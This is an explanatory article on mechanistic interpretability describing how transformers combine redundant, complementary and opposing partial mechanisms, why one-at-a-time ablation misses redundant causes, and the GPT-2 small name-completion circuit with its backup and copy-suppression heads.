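# How neural networks combine redundant partial mechanisms for a single task

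## What does it mean for a network to have several mechanisms for one task?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network takes from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps by examining the network's computations and altering them to see what changes. Researchers have repeatedly found that a network has more than one way of doing the same thing. When a language model is given a question about a capital city or a sum, it may run several partial procedures in parallel. Some supply different pieces of the answer, some duplicate one another, and some counteract the others.

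When a network has several partial mechanisms for one task, researchers face the practical question of how to find them and work out how their outputs combine. There is also a philosophical question about whether a collection of partial mechanisms can count as understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models are polyphonic, or many-voiced. They think it is misleading to assume that a model which understands a subject has a single grasp of it, which shows equally in solving problems, explaining the solutions and spotting mistakes. People usually make this assumption about each other, and Queloz and Beckmann think it works well enough for humans, though it is an open question whether human understanding is really organised so differently. Answering these questions requires a clear idea of what the mechanisms are.

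### How a transformer scores the next word

Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

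Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because all the layers exchange information through it and it does no processing of its own. A component "reads" from the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

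Every layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At the last word, for example, a head can score the earlier words, take information from those that match best, and add it to the stream at the last word. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes heads as mainly routing and combining information, and MLP layers as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

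Since every component adds, the vector at the end is a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l} (a_l + m_l)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector, $a_l$ is the total output of the heads in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. To get the logits, the model rescales this vector and compares it with one fixed direction $u_t$ for each token $t$:

$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{x_{\text{final}} \cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

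The logit is therefore also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP layer. Each term is that component's direct contribution to the score of $t$. The scaling factor $\sigma$ complicates this because it depends on the whole stream, so a change in one component slightly rescales all the others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run, which makes each layer's effect on the logits exactly linear.

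A single logit means little, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. This equals the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025). A logit difference of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means the right answer is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

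In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured these contributions on a real task. They gave models with three to four billion parameters up to a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, followed by a new sentence to label. On each prompt, the direct contributions of all heads and MLP layers summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's logit. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats, so an answer of 1.3 nats required at least seven heads.

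Addition also explains how several mechanisms can act on one answer without a coordinator. A conventional program with two procedures for one job needs code that picks between them or merges their results. A transformer merges them by adding their outputs. If one head copies a city's name from the text and an MLP layer supplies a different city from a stored fact, both cities' scores rise, and the one with the larger total becomes the answer. Neither component needs information about the other. Elhage and colleagues add that whatever a component writes persists until a later one deletes it. The stream also has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and a head often works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to it without interfering with each other's signals. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that partial, duplicate and conflicting signals can coexist in such a network without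 a central component to reconcile them, though they note that the architecture allows this but does not require it.

An early component can also change the answer indirectly, because later heads read what it wrote to the stream and this changes what they contribute. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons read an earlier signal and write its negative, which would free up space in the stream. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examines newer architectures that keep several parallel streams instead of one and mix them through learned matrices. Most existing methods of analysis do not transfer directly to these architectures.

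### Features, edges and circuits

Heads and MLP layers are parts of the architecture, and researchers use a few more terms to describe what they compute. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that represents a recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this is about France". For Barez and colleagues, a feature's activity should predict that the property is present, and changing the feature should change the model's behaviour to match. An edge is a connection through which one component reads what another wrote. A circuit is the subset of components and edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task.

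"Mechanism" is the loosest of these words, covering any organised set of parts and steps that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit. Barez and colleagues warn that a researcher who has found one causal pathway may not be able to tell whether it is enough to produce the behaviour or is one of several mechanisms that jointly produce it.

### Complementary, redundant and opposing mechanisms

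Queloz and Beckmann distinguish complementary, redundant and opposing contributions from different pathways. Complementary mechanisms each supply only part of the answer, so the network needs them in combination. Redundant mechanisms can each do the whole job, which makes any one of them dispensable. An opposing mechanism lowers the score of the model's answer. A special case of redundancy is the backup component, which matters little in the intact model but much more after another component is removed.

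An invented example shows all of these at once. Take the prompt "Marie flew from Rome to Lyon. The capital of the country where she landed is". The right answer is Paris. The tempting wrong one is Rome, a capital that the prompt has just named. Suppose that four components matter, and that they add these amounts to the two logits:

| Component | What it does | Adds to Paris | Adds to Rome | Effect on the logit difference |
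|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model | Favours a capital named in the text | 0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Head A | Carries over that Lyon is in France | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Head B | Marks Rome as the place she left | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| MLP layer C | Recalls Paris from "Lyon" and "capital" | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Head D | Lowers the leading answer | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The model answers Paris, with about 33 times the probability of Rome. Without C, the difference falls to 0.5, which is still enough for Paris. A and B are complementary here because removing either one as well lowers the difference to −1.0, and the model then answers Rome.

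Restoring C and removing both A and B again gives a difference of 0.5. Either C or the pair can produce the answer without the other, so they are redundant even though all three components contribute in the intact model. D is the opposing component, and without it the difference would be 4.0. B also writes a negative number, but that number lowers the score of Rome, which is not the model's answer.

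So far each component writes the same amount whatever the others do. Suppose instead that C adds only 0.2 to Paris while A's signal is in the stream, and 1.6 when the signal is missing. The intact model now has a difference of 0.7. A researcher who removes C sees the difference drop to 0.5 and may well conclude that C is a minor part. Removing A takes away 1.5, but C's increase makes up 1.4 of that, so the difference ends at 0.6. If C had not responded, the difference would have been −0.8 and the model would have answered Rome. C is a backup for A, and the edge from A to C holds C's output down in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real model with 7 billion parameters. After they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before.

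*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes complementary mechanisms in a transformer that fills a grid with digits under constraints on rows, columns and boxes. Some of its heads lower the score of any digit that a column already contains, and others do the same for rows or for boxes. A column head cannot determine a cell's digit alone, since the row may rule out a digit that the column allows. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a comparable way, with one pathway for the sum's rough size and another for its last digit.

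Redundant mechanisms can operate at the same time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives an example involving facts that change with the year, such as the team a player belongs to. The date influences the model's answer by two routes. On most questions, either route can support the right answer without the other, but the model usually uses both. Their effects roughly add, and together they account for 69% to 90% of the date's influence, depending on the model.

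In Gao and Gao's labelling task, the opposing components are about two dozen heads that they call brakes, which write against whichever label appeared last. Removing the brakes nearly triples the model's margin for the right label, but it also leaves the model biased towards the most recent label. A component can therefore oppose the right answer on many prompts and still be useful across all of them.

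Some cases fit the scheme less well. About ninety heads in the same circuit look up the labels of matching examples. A single head can tell the two classes apart, so the heads largely duplicate one another in the information they use. They are complementary in strength, because no head writes enough to determine the answer on its own, and when Gao and Gao amplified a few of them, those few could not replace the rest. A mechanism may also add next to nothing. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains models' choice of pronouns by a mixture of three mechanisms, based on recency, stereotype and "group binding". The mixture reproduces almost all of the models' behaviour, but dropping group binding sometimes makes no difference, and for several models it even improves the match.

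### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

The number of mechanisms a network has for a task depends on the size of the parts one counts. In Gao and Gao's models, about twenty heads copy the class of each example sentence to its label. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six named heads has no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. The top twenty together account for 64% to 92%, so the mechanism is hard to detect without examining the heads as a group. One can likewise count the brakes as two dozen opposing components or as one opposing mechanism. In the Paris example, one could count A and B as a single pathway that uses the details of the journey. Their complementarity would then lie inside that pathway, and only its redundancy with C would remain visible.

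Features have the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues group several related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as the "Texas" feature because they play much the same role.

Researchers also disagree about the smallest useful unit. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work replaces them with features that a second network learns to extract. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as such features do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*. Neuron poles treat a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after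 all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this guarantees a complete understanding, because a neuron with a clear meaning on its own may serve another purpose in combination with others.

Nanda's worry matters more than the percentage for the question of several mechanisms. Even a perfect label for every part would not show which parts duplicate each other. For example, the second column of the table above doesn't show that C can stand in for A and B. To learn that, a researcher has to remove a part and observe what the rest of the network does.

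## Why can removing one part at a time give the wrong answer?

If two components can do the same job, switching off either one changes little, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. How often this happens depends on both the network and the test, because the standard tests measure different things.

### Ways of removing a component

Later layers always receive some vector from a component, so researchers remove its output by replacing it with another vector. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text.

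Setting a removed head's output to zero is an arbitrary choice. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant input, so zeroing the head may disturb more than the task under study. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because of this dependence, and instead replaced outputs with their average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a head outputs a name but erases which name it is.

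Replacing a part's activity with its average can also create an unnatural state. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) mentions the possibility of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Their average is the circle's centre, a state that no text produces. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), some researchers prefer resampling because every value comes from a real input.

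The value used to replace a part's activity can decide the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for two-option questions about capitals. Zeroing them cut the model's margin for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activity hardly varied between questions. The answer depended on that nearly constant activity, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about any particular capital. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes this as the difference between removing a level and moving a contrast.

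### Patching in two directions

Activation patching is a controlled form of resampling in which the two texts differ in one chosen respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the components' outputs, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by the saved version. If the model's answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that responds to both prompts in the same way, such as one that detects English text, has no effect.

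Researchers call the prompt whose behaviour they want to explain the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. There are two ways to combine them:

- Noising puts one corrupted value into a clean run, to see whether the behaviour breaks.
- Denoising puts one clean value into a corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour comes back.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. But restoring a late component can bring the answer back even if that component isn't sufficient on its own, because its clean value already reflects the clean outputs of the earlier components it depends on, which remain corrupted during the test.

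### Attribution, and direct versus total effect

Attribution assigns each component a share of the output without removing anything. The simplest method, direct logit attribution, takes the component's own term in the sum that gives the logit difference, which is its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect of a change as its effect on the output when every other component keeps its original value. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the responses of later components. In the second version of the Paris example, head A directly adds 1.5 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.1 because C then adds 1.4 more.

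McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removing the layer could also break whatever depends on it. For most layers and prompts in their model, the total effect was smaller. Early layers instead had large total effects and almost no direct effects. Outside the late layers, the two measures were barely correlated, so one can't be used in place of the other.

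Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate a component's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. It changes only what the component sends along chosen connections, for example straight to the logits, and leaves what other heads receive from it unchanged.

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Gradient-based attribution is much cheaper, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all components at once. The gradient is the rate at which the output $L$ changes when a component's value $x_i$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the corrupted value $\tilde{x}_i$ and the clean one gives an estimate of the effect of noising:

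$$L(x_i \to \tilde{x}_i) - L \approx (\tilde{x}_i - x_i)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. It fails if the output is flat near the clean value but drops farther from it.

### Three ways of combining two inputs

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a tiny network to show when these methods fail. Two heads, A and B, feed one later component. Each head writes 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the later component receives the sum $x$. It then applies one of three functions, where ReLU is the operation that turns negative numbers into zero:

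- AND: $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which needs both heads.
- OR: $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, for which either head is enough.
- ADDER: $\text{ReLU}(x)$, to which each head contributes a share. Head B writes 1.5 in this case.

| Gate | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Both off | Loss from corrupting A | Gain from restoring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
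| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising starts with both heads on. Under OR, corrupting either head alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still on. A researcher who tests them separately finds no effect, even though corrupting both drops the output to 0. Denoising starts with both heads off, and it fails under AND instead, because restoring either head alone leaves the output at 0 while the other is still off. Under ADDER, changing either head alone changes the output in both tests.

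Gradients have the same problem. In the clean OR network, $x$ is 2, where the function is flat, so the gradient estimate of each head's effect is exactly zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that noising can recover every input of an AND or an ADDER but not of an OR, while denoising can recover every input of an OR or an ADDER but not of an AND. How many of an OR's inputs noising recovers depends on the search method. A greedy search tests connections one at a time and removes those that seem not to matter. Removing the first input of an OR makes the second essential, so the search keeps the second. The order of testing therefore determines which input remains. Methods that learn which connections to keep also keep only one input, and gradient methods recover neither.

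Their solution is to run both directions and compare the results. Connections found only by noising belong to ANDs, those found only by denoising belong to ORs, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. They checked these labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one input of an OR had little effect. With an AND, removing the second input added little to the damage from the first, but with an ADDER it added a lot. On the name-completion task, the inputs of an OR nearly always came from components with the same function, and those of an AND from components with different functions. This supports the idea that OR connections are interchangeable copies.

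However, the labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections appear only in the noising results and look like ANDs. Chen and colleagues deal with this by making both searches keep the same number.

### Measuring the interaction

The difference between the gates can be expressed as one number. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the loss in output when a researcher ablates the set of components $S$. The interaction of A and B is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses:

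$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\})$$

For the three gates this gives:

- AND: $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$
- OR: $1 - 0 - 0 = +1$
- ADDER: $2.5 - 1 - 1.5 = 0$

A positive interaction means that A matters more once B is gone, and a negative one means that it matters less. In this two-part network, the interaction also equals the gain from restoring A minus the loss from corrupting it, as the last two columns of the table show, so the difference between the two patching results measures the interaction.

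*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. In a transformer, information can always travel around a component through the residual stream. The paper shows that noising and denoising differ by an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. In GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task, restoring one head raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting the same head lowered it by only 0.29. That head ranked first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising. Nine other heads ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them did by denoising.

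The size of the gap depends on the prompts. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For name completion in GPT-2 medium, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, the correlation was 0.15. Close agreement may therefore mean only that the clean and corrupted prompts were too similar to reveal an interaction.

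The sign of the interaction is easy to misread. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same formula to a network that classifies sprays of particles, and treats negative values as evidence of redundancy. For one pair of heads, the separate losses add up to 2.24 and the joint loss is 0.73. So removing at least one of the heads alone must cause a loss of 1.12 or more, which is worse than removing both. Interchangeable heads would show small separate losses and a large joint loss. These two heads are similar by another measure, but their ablation results look more like an AND than an OR.

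The interaction also depends on what the researcher counts as the output. In the first version of the Paris example, removing C lowers the logit difference by 3.0, removing A lowers it by 1.5, and removing both lowers it by 4.5. The interaction is zero, so A and C form an ADDER. If the researcher only records whether the answer is Paris, neither removal alone has an effect, but removing both changes the answer to Rome, so the same two components look like an OR. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for exploratory work partly because right-or-wrong scores miss contributions that are too small to change the answer.

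### Testing a whole circuit

A circuit can pass a reasonable test and still leave out half of the redundant parts. Wang and colleagues write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when they ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ for the whole model's average logit difference. A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Under OR, a circuit that contains only head A is perfectly faithful, because both it and the model output 1.

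Completeness is stricter. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when a researcher removes the same components from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the following should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Removing A from both the OR circuit and the full model shows that the circuit is incomplete. The circuit's output falls to 0, while the model still outputs 1 because it has B. A full check for completeness would repeat this comparison for every subset of the circuit's parts. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample.

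*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) tests completeness with less computation by removing the whole circuit and measuring how well the model still does the task. If the model does badly, the circuit counts as complete. This test detects when a circuit is missing one input of an OR, but not when it is missing one input of an AND, because removing the other input is enough to ruin the output. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit can omit all but one input of each OR, and that the smallest circuit that passes this completeness test can omit all but one input of each AND, so a circuit needs to pass both the faithfulness test and the completeness test.

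### Causal overdetermination

Philosophers call the OR problem causal overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. It is a standard objection to the "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Either dose alone would have killed Bob, so in this OR case the but-for test counts neither as a cause of his death. In the AND case, where each gives him half a lethal dose, the test correctly counts both as causes.

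Theories that handle both cases still differ on mixed ones. Suppose that Jane gives half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives a whole one. Under a test from legal theory, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some sufficient set of conditions, so only Julie's act counts. Other definitions count both acts. Dyrkolbotn prefers to treat causes as contributions, so that Jane's status does not depend on exactly how much poison she gave. Attribution methods do something similar when they give every component a share of the credit.

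Mueller applies the problem to neural networks. Almost all causal methods in interpretability are versions of the but-for test, since they change a component and check whether the output changes. Suppose two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum activation. The third neuron's activation is only slightly higher with both active than with one, so changing just one of them has a small effect, and the researcher may discard both. Redundancy is common in trained networks, since researchers can prune much of a network without a significant loss of performance. Mueller concludes that one-at-a-time methods miss an unknown number of causes.

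Mueller argues that the components missed by removing one part at a time are not random. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the results would systematically miss those kinds. This is a reason not to accept the omissions just to keep the search tractable. Because effects in networks come in degrees, a redundant part should still have a small measurable effect. Mueller accepts this but points out that researchers usually keep only the components above some threshold, so a part with a small effect can still be left out.

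Backup components are a related case that philosophers call preemption. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. In preemption, one cause prevents the other from acting, whereas in overdetermination both act at once. Mueller thinks preemption is easier to discover, because a researcher can remove the parts already found and check whether new ones become important.

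In 2024, Mueller could point to backups in large language models but not to clear cases of simultaneous overdetermination, and noted that several causes of one effect usually just add up. Yavuz's later measurements seem consistent with this. In a second experiment, on two-step questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz patched all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons for each question. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction above the noise threshold. But Yavuz had chosen the neurons by their individual effects, either measured or estimated from gradients. Neurons in an OR have small individual effects by either method, so few of them could have been chosen.

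*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives stronger evidence of redundancy, though in a language model with an unusual kind of MLP layer. One unit in that layer distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating the unit's output changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Removing that feature's direction from the whole layer's output, and so from every unit that carried it, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

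### What the remedies cost

The direct remedy is to ablate components together, but testing pairs is not always enough. If any one of three heads can do a job, removing two of them has no effect, and only removing all three reveals their role. The number of combinations also grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of all sizes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider an exact search intractable for the models that researchers most want to understand.

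Mueller recommends patching in both directions, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, and this only about doubles the compute. It finds simple ANDs and ORs, but it can miss mixtures of the two. Suppose that a component is active when at least two of its three inputs are on. If all three are on, corrupting one leaves two on, so the component stays active. If all three are off, restoring one leaves the other two off, so the component stays inactive. Patching one input at a time therefore has no effect in either direction, even though the three inputs determine the output.

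Scores that take less computation, calculated from the intact model, cannot make up for this. Gong, Lu and colleagues prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Three gradient-based methods scored between 0.58 and 0.67 at identifying GPT-2 small's known backup heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known group of components and measure how much more each remaining one matters afterwards. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of components, but the researcher must already know which group to remove. Wang and colleagues had such a group in GPT-2 small because they had first worked out which heads copy the name into the answer.

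## What did researchers find behind one name-completion task?

To complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to score Mary above John. Over 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues found the name-copying heads by working backwards from the answer with path patching. They looked for heads that directly change the logits, then for heads that change where those heads attend, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

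The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that record to locate the first "John" |
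| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute much more once the name movers are gone |

### Finding the repeated name

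Two groups of attention heads detect the repetition when the model processes the second "John". The duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction heads rely on a previous-token head, which has already recorded, at the word after the first "John", that the preceding word was "John". They match the second "John" to that record. Both groups then record the position of the first "John".

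The circuit needs both groups, even though they look like duplicates of each other. Without the rest of the model, the circuit has a logit difference of about 3.1. This fell to 0.60 when Wang and colleagues removed the duplicate-token heads, and to 0.97 when they removed the induction heads instead. The two groups are complementary in strength, like the label-lookup heads in Gao and Gao's circuit.

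### Turning attention away from it

An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the current word, with a key vector at each earlier word, and attends most to the words whose keys best match the query. The S-inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. This changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend less to "John".

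The S-inhibition heads send two signals. The position signal carries the place of the first "John", and the token signal carries the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from altered sentences, for example ones with the names in swapped positions or with random new names, and patched them into the original run. A simple sum describes the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

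$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 when the signal is correct and −1 when it points to the wrong name, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. The two signals thus behave like the inputs of an ADDER, with more weight on the position signal. The measured difference still favoured Mary by 1.77 when only the token signal was wrong, but it fell to −0.99, favouring John, when only the position signal was wrong.

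Because the model relies on repetition, it can also be misled. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect, so the length of the text was not the cause.

### Copying the other name

With attention to "John" suppressed, the three name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed many names through the heads' output weights. For more than 95% of the names, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 score 98% on the same test with the sign reversed, so they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

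The circuit consists only of attention heads, and the MLP layers keep running in every test of it. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little damage, but removing all of those later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means John had the higher logit. A researcher ablating one layer at a time would have dismissed these layers too. Their part in the task is still largely unexplained.

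### What happens without the name movers

Since the name movers seem to produce the answer, removing all three should ruin it. Yet in Wang and colleagues' test the logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a single sentence template, for which the intact model has a logit difference of 2.57. Without the name movers it was 2.29, a loss of 0.28. They then compared the damage from removing heads together with the sum of the losses from removing each head alone:

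| Heads removed | Separate losses added up | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss is roughly equal to the sum of the separate losses. For the two groups, the interaction formula gives 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is positive, as expected when each group can stand in for the other.

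Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, found a larger effect with mean ablation on one template. Removing the name movers caused a drop of 0.46, removing the backups caused a drop of 0.35, and removing both caused a drop of 1.87. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests methods for predicting the effects of interventions, also reproduced the backup behaviour by ablating whole groups.

But the backups explain only part of the recovery. Gong and colleagues found that the name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference in the intact model. After the name movers are removed, the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the compensation from attention heads therefore comes from outside the backup group. With all eleven name movers and backups removed, the model still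 has a logit difference of 1.27.

The backup group is somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and selected the eight heads that then had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". The heads are grouped by how they respond to an ablation, and they don't all share a mechanism.

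Wang and colleagues' full circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, but a version without the backup and negative heads is about as faithful. The full circuit did better on completeness, matching the model more closely when the researchers removed the same random subsets or whole classes of heads from both. However, a search for the worst subsets found some whose removal left the circuit and the model differing by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, so it is unclear what the circuit lacks.

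### Copy suppression

The negative name movers seem counterproductive, since they lower the score of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain this by looking at what head 10.7 does in ordinary text. They call its main job copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
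2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which helps the correct word "war".

In the name task, the name movers have just predicted "Mary", which has already appeared in the text, so the head lowers that word's score. The same operation prevents bad repetitions elsewhere. In this task it works against the right answer, but usually not strongly enough to change the model's output.

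McDougall and colleagues tested this explanation on the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7%, the head's query best matches the key of the token that earlier components predict. The researchers then deleted everything the head does on web text except copy suppression. What remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect when measured by the change in the model's output probabilities, and 45% when measured by the absolute change in its prediction error. They do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

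Copy suppression also produces self-repair. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower its score less and part of the lost logit difference returns. McDougall and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by removing the name movers and measuring how the direct contribution of each later component changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, and the researchers attribute almost all of that share to copy suppression.

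The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. The trigger is unclear. Name movers write partly along the direction that raises Mary's logit, but removing that part of the signal hardly changed the response of most backups, so some other information in the name movers' output must control them. Even the negative heads depend only partly on that direction.

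The opposing heads are also partly redundant with each other. Head 10.7 lowers a word's score first, which leaves a weaker prediction for head 11.10 to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the word more strongly.

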